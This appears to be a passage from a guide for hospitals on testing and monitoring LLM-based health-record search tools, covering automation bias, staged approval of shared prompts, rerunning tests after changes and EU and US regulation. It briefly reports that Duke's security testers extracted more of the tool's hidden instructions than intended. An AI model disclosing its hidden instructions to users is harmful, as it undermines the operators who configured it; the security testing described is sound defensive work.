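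Fresh questions can supplement this sample. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) introduces BRIE, which uses a language model to write new questions and answers from patients' notes so that clinicians don't have to keep updating the test. These questions, like EHRNoteQA's, will mostly concern information that is in the notes.

### How staff come to check less

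Most hospitals rely on clinicians to catch the tool's errors. But checking takes time, and a clinician who has found nothing wrong in the last 30 answers has little reason to open the source for the next one. The tendency to accept a computer's suggestions without checking them is called automation bias.

A more accurate tool can lead to more missed errors if staff check its answers less often. Suppose one tool is wrong 10% of the time and staff check 80% of its answers. If every check finds the error, 2% of all answers are wrong and go uncaught. A second tool is wrong only 5% of the time, but staff trust it more and check 40% of its answers, so 3% are wrong and go uncaught.

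In the evaluation of Epic's summaries, 45.9% of the clinicians surveyed felt comfortable relying on the output with little verification. With about seven flagged facts per summary, this looks like too much trust, although Yesil Science presents it as a lack of trust.

In the Duke trial, by contrast, participants rated their own performance slightly lower when they used Scout, although the graders found their work at least as good. They had only just started using it, and Gao and colleagues expect the gap in self-ratings to shrink with experience. If it does, the hospital should find out whether people have become better at checking the tool's output or have stopped checking it.

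A quick check can also miss some errors. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge summary task in Scout found that the tool sometimes misread doses described in words and added them up wrongly. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the results looked plausible and that only reviewers who knew how doctors write such notes could spot the mistake. The team told Scout to copy medication details word for word and not to calculate doses.

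Links to the source make checking quicker. NYU Langone Health in New York added them to every fact in its AI summaries after a study there, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. William Small, who led the study, warned that AI can convince clinicians that what it shows them is correct. But a link helps only if people open it, so a hospital should measure whether they do:

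1. **Count how often users open a source.** Compare each user's first month with later ones. A fall is not necessarily bad for simple lookups, but it is for questions about allergies or doses.
2. **Plant errors in a training exercise.** Give clinicians a test patient and ten answers, two of them wrong, and count how many they catch. Repeat this after six months. The exercise must use a test patient, never a real one.
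3. **Compare answers with what staff wrote.** If the monthly sample contains a wrong answer, check whether it reached a note or an order.

### Preparing for launch

Use can grow much faster than a pilot suggests. Duke opened Scout to 8,306 accounts on July 9, 2026. New users rose from about three a day over the previous ten months to 61 a day over the next 29 days. Weekly users rose from 317 to 1,299 within two weeks, so a team that waited until after launch to organise its monitoring would have fallen behind at once.

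Before that launch, Duke's security office spent several months checking whether the tool could leak data. Its testers tried and failed to get information about one patient while working in another's record, but they extracted more of Scout's hidden instructions than the developers had intended. Other clinicians assessed accuracy separately.

Scout users can save a prompt and share it with colleagues. Duke asks for more evidence as the number of users grows:

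| Users of a saved prompt | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| 1 | None beyond Scout's own approval; the user checks every result |
| About 1–5 | Over 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance in at least five patient cases |
| About 6–20 | At least 30 runs graded, including for safety, with a central review |
| Everyone eligible | Approval, plus continuing automatic checks |

This is a sensible way to use limited reviewing time, but the lower steps are weak tests. If each of five cases either passes or fails, a score above 85% requires passing all five. A prompt that works only 80% of the time would still pass all five about a third of the time. Yeh and colleagues note that nobody has independently validated the thresholds. By August 2026, users had saved 752 prompts and run them 15,322 times, but only two of the prompts had reached the top level. The safety of the other 750 still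 depended largely on individuals and small teams checking the results.

### What to rerun after a change

A test result applies to one combination of model, prompt and data, and all three can change after launch, sometimes without notice from the vendor. The hospital should keep its local test set, with the reference answers and the tool's old answers, and rerun the parts that a change could affect:

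| What changed | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| Model or effort setting | The whole set, several times, including unanswerable questions |
| Prompt | The whole set, because a fix for one task can affect others |
| Search settings or time range | Questions about old events, and the check on which documents reached the tool |
| Tables, codes or laboratory units | Each drug and test under all its names, and the written definitions |
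| A new source, such as scanned letters | Questions with conflicting sources, and the test that hides one source at a time |
| A new department | A new sample of that department's questions |
| The LLM judge | A sample that clinicians have also graded |

The tester should compare the old and new answers question by question. If the old model got 170 of 200 right and the new one gets 172, the new model may have fixed 14 answers and broken 12. A pharmacist should look at those 12 before the switch. The tester should also rerun the old version, if it is still available, because some answers change from run to run even without an update.

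Shah and colleagues rerun the tests for their fixed tasks whenever a model changes or its developer withdraws it. They also periodically fetch some test patients' records again and compare them with the saved copies. A difference can reveal a broken connection or a change in how staff write their notes, even if the model is the same.

In Brussels, a new model has to pass two stages before everyone gets it. Griot and colleagues first test it on MedQA and a set of the hospital's own tasks, then let selected physicians use it for a fixed period. The hospital's tasks and the physicians' trial are the useful parts, since MedQA doesn't involve patient records.

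Some important changes don't look like updates. Between May and July 2026, Duke replaced Scout's option to search a patient's whole history with one that covers two years. In May, 31.7% of tasks used the old option. Searching the whole history had a median cost of $1.51 per task, compared with $0.13 for searching the last 30 days, so other hospitals may well feel pressure to set similar limits. Unless users can choose a longer period, a tool limited to two years can't retrieve the reason a patient stopped a drug six years ago, no matter how well it answered that question before.

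In May 2026, Duke's developers found that one part of Scout could fail in the middle of a search and leave the model to write an answer without any evidence. Scout checked for this, but too early. The developers moved the check to just before the answer and added two automatic tests that run before every new version. A hospital should likewise add a permanent question to its test set for each serious error it finds.

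When an error reaches staff, the hospital has to find out who saw it. Duke logs every use of a saved prompt with the response and its sources, so it can trace the users a defect may have affected. Buyers should ask whether a vendor's log makes this possible and how long the vendor keeps it.

### What outside bodies expect

In the European Union, a tool like this can count as a medical device. The Brussels hospital notified the Belgian medicines agency of its assistant as an "in-house medical device", a category that lets hospitals build devices for their own use if they meet requirements for safety, performance and quality management. The assistant's intended use puts it in class IIa, a middle category of risk. A hospital that buys a tool can't use the in-house category and would have to ask the vendor about the tool's regulatory status.

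Griot and colleagues also prepared for the EU's AI Act, whose rules for high-risk systems take effect in stages. They documented the tool's intended use and known limits, kept a record of every model version, and set up post-launch monitoring. They found that staff rarely rate answers, which suggests that this monitoring can't rely on a feedback button alone.

In the United States, an industry group called the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) publishes voluntary guidance. Its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for discharge summaries recommends testing before deployment with a nine-item questionnaire on note quality. A hospital could use the questionnaire for long summaries, but it is a poor fit for a one-line answer about creatinine, where the main questions are whether the number is right and covers the right dates.
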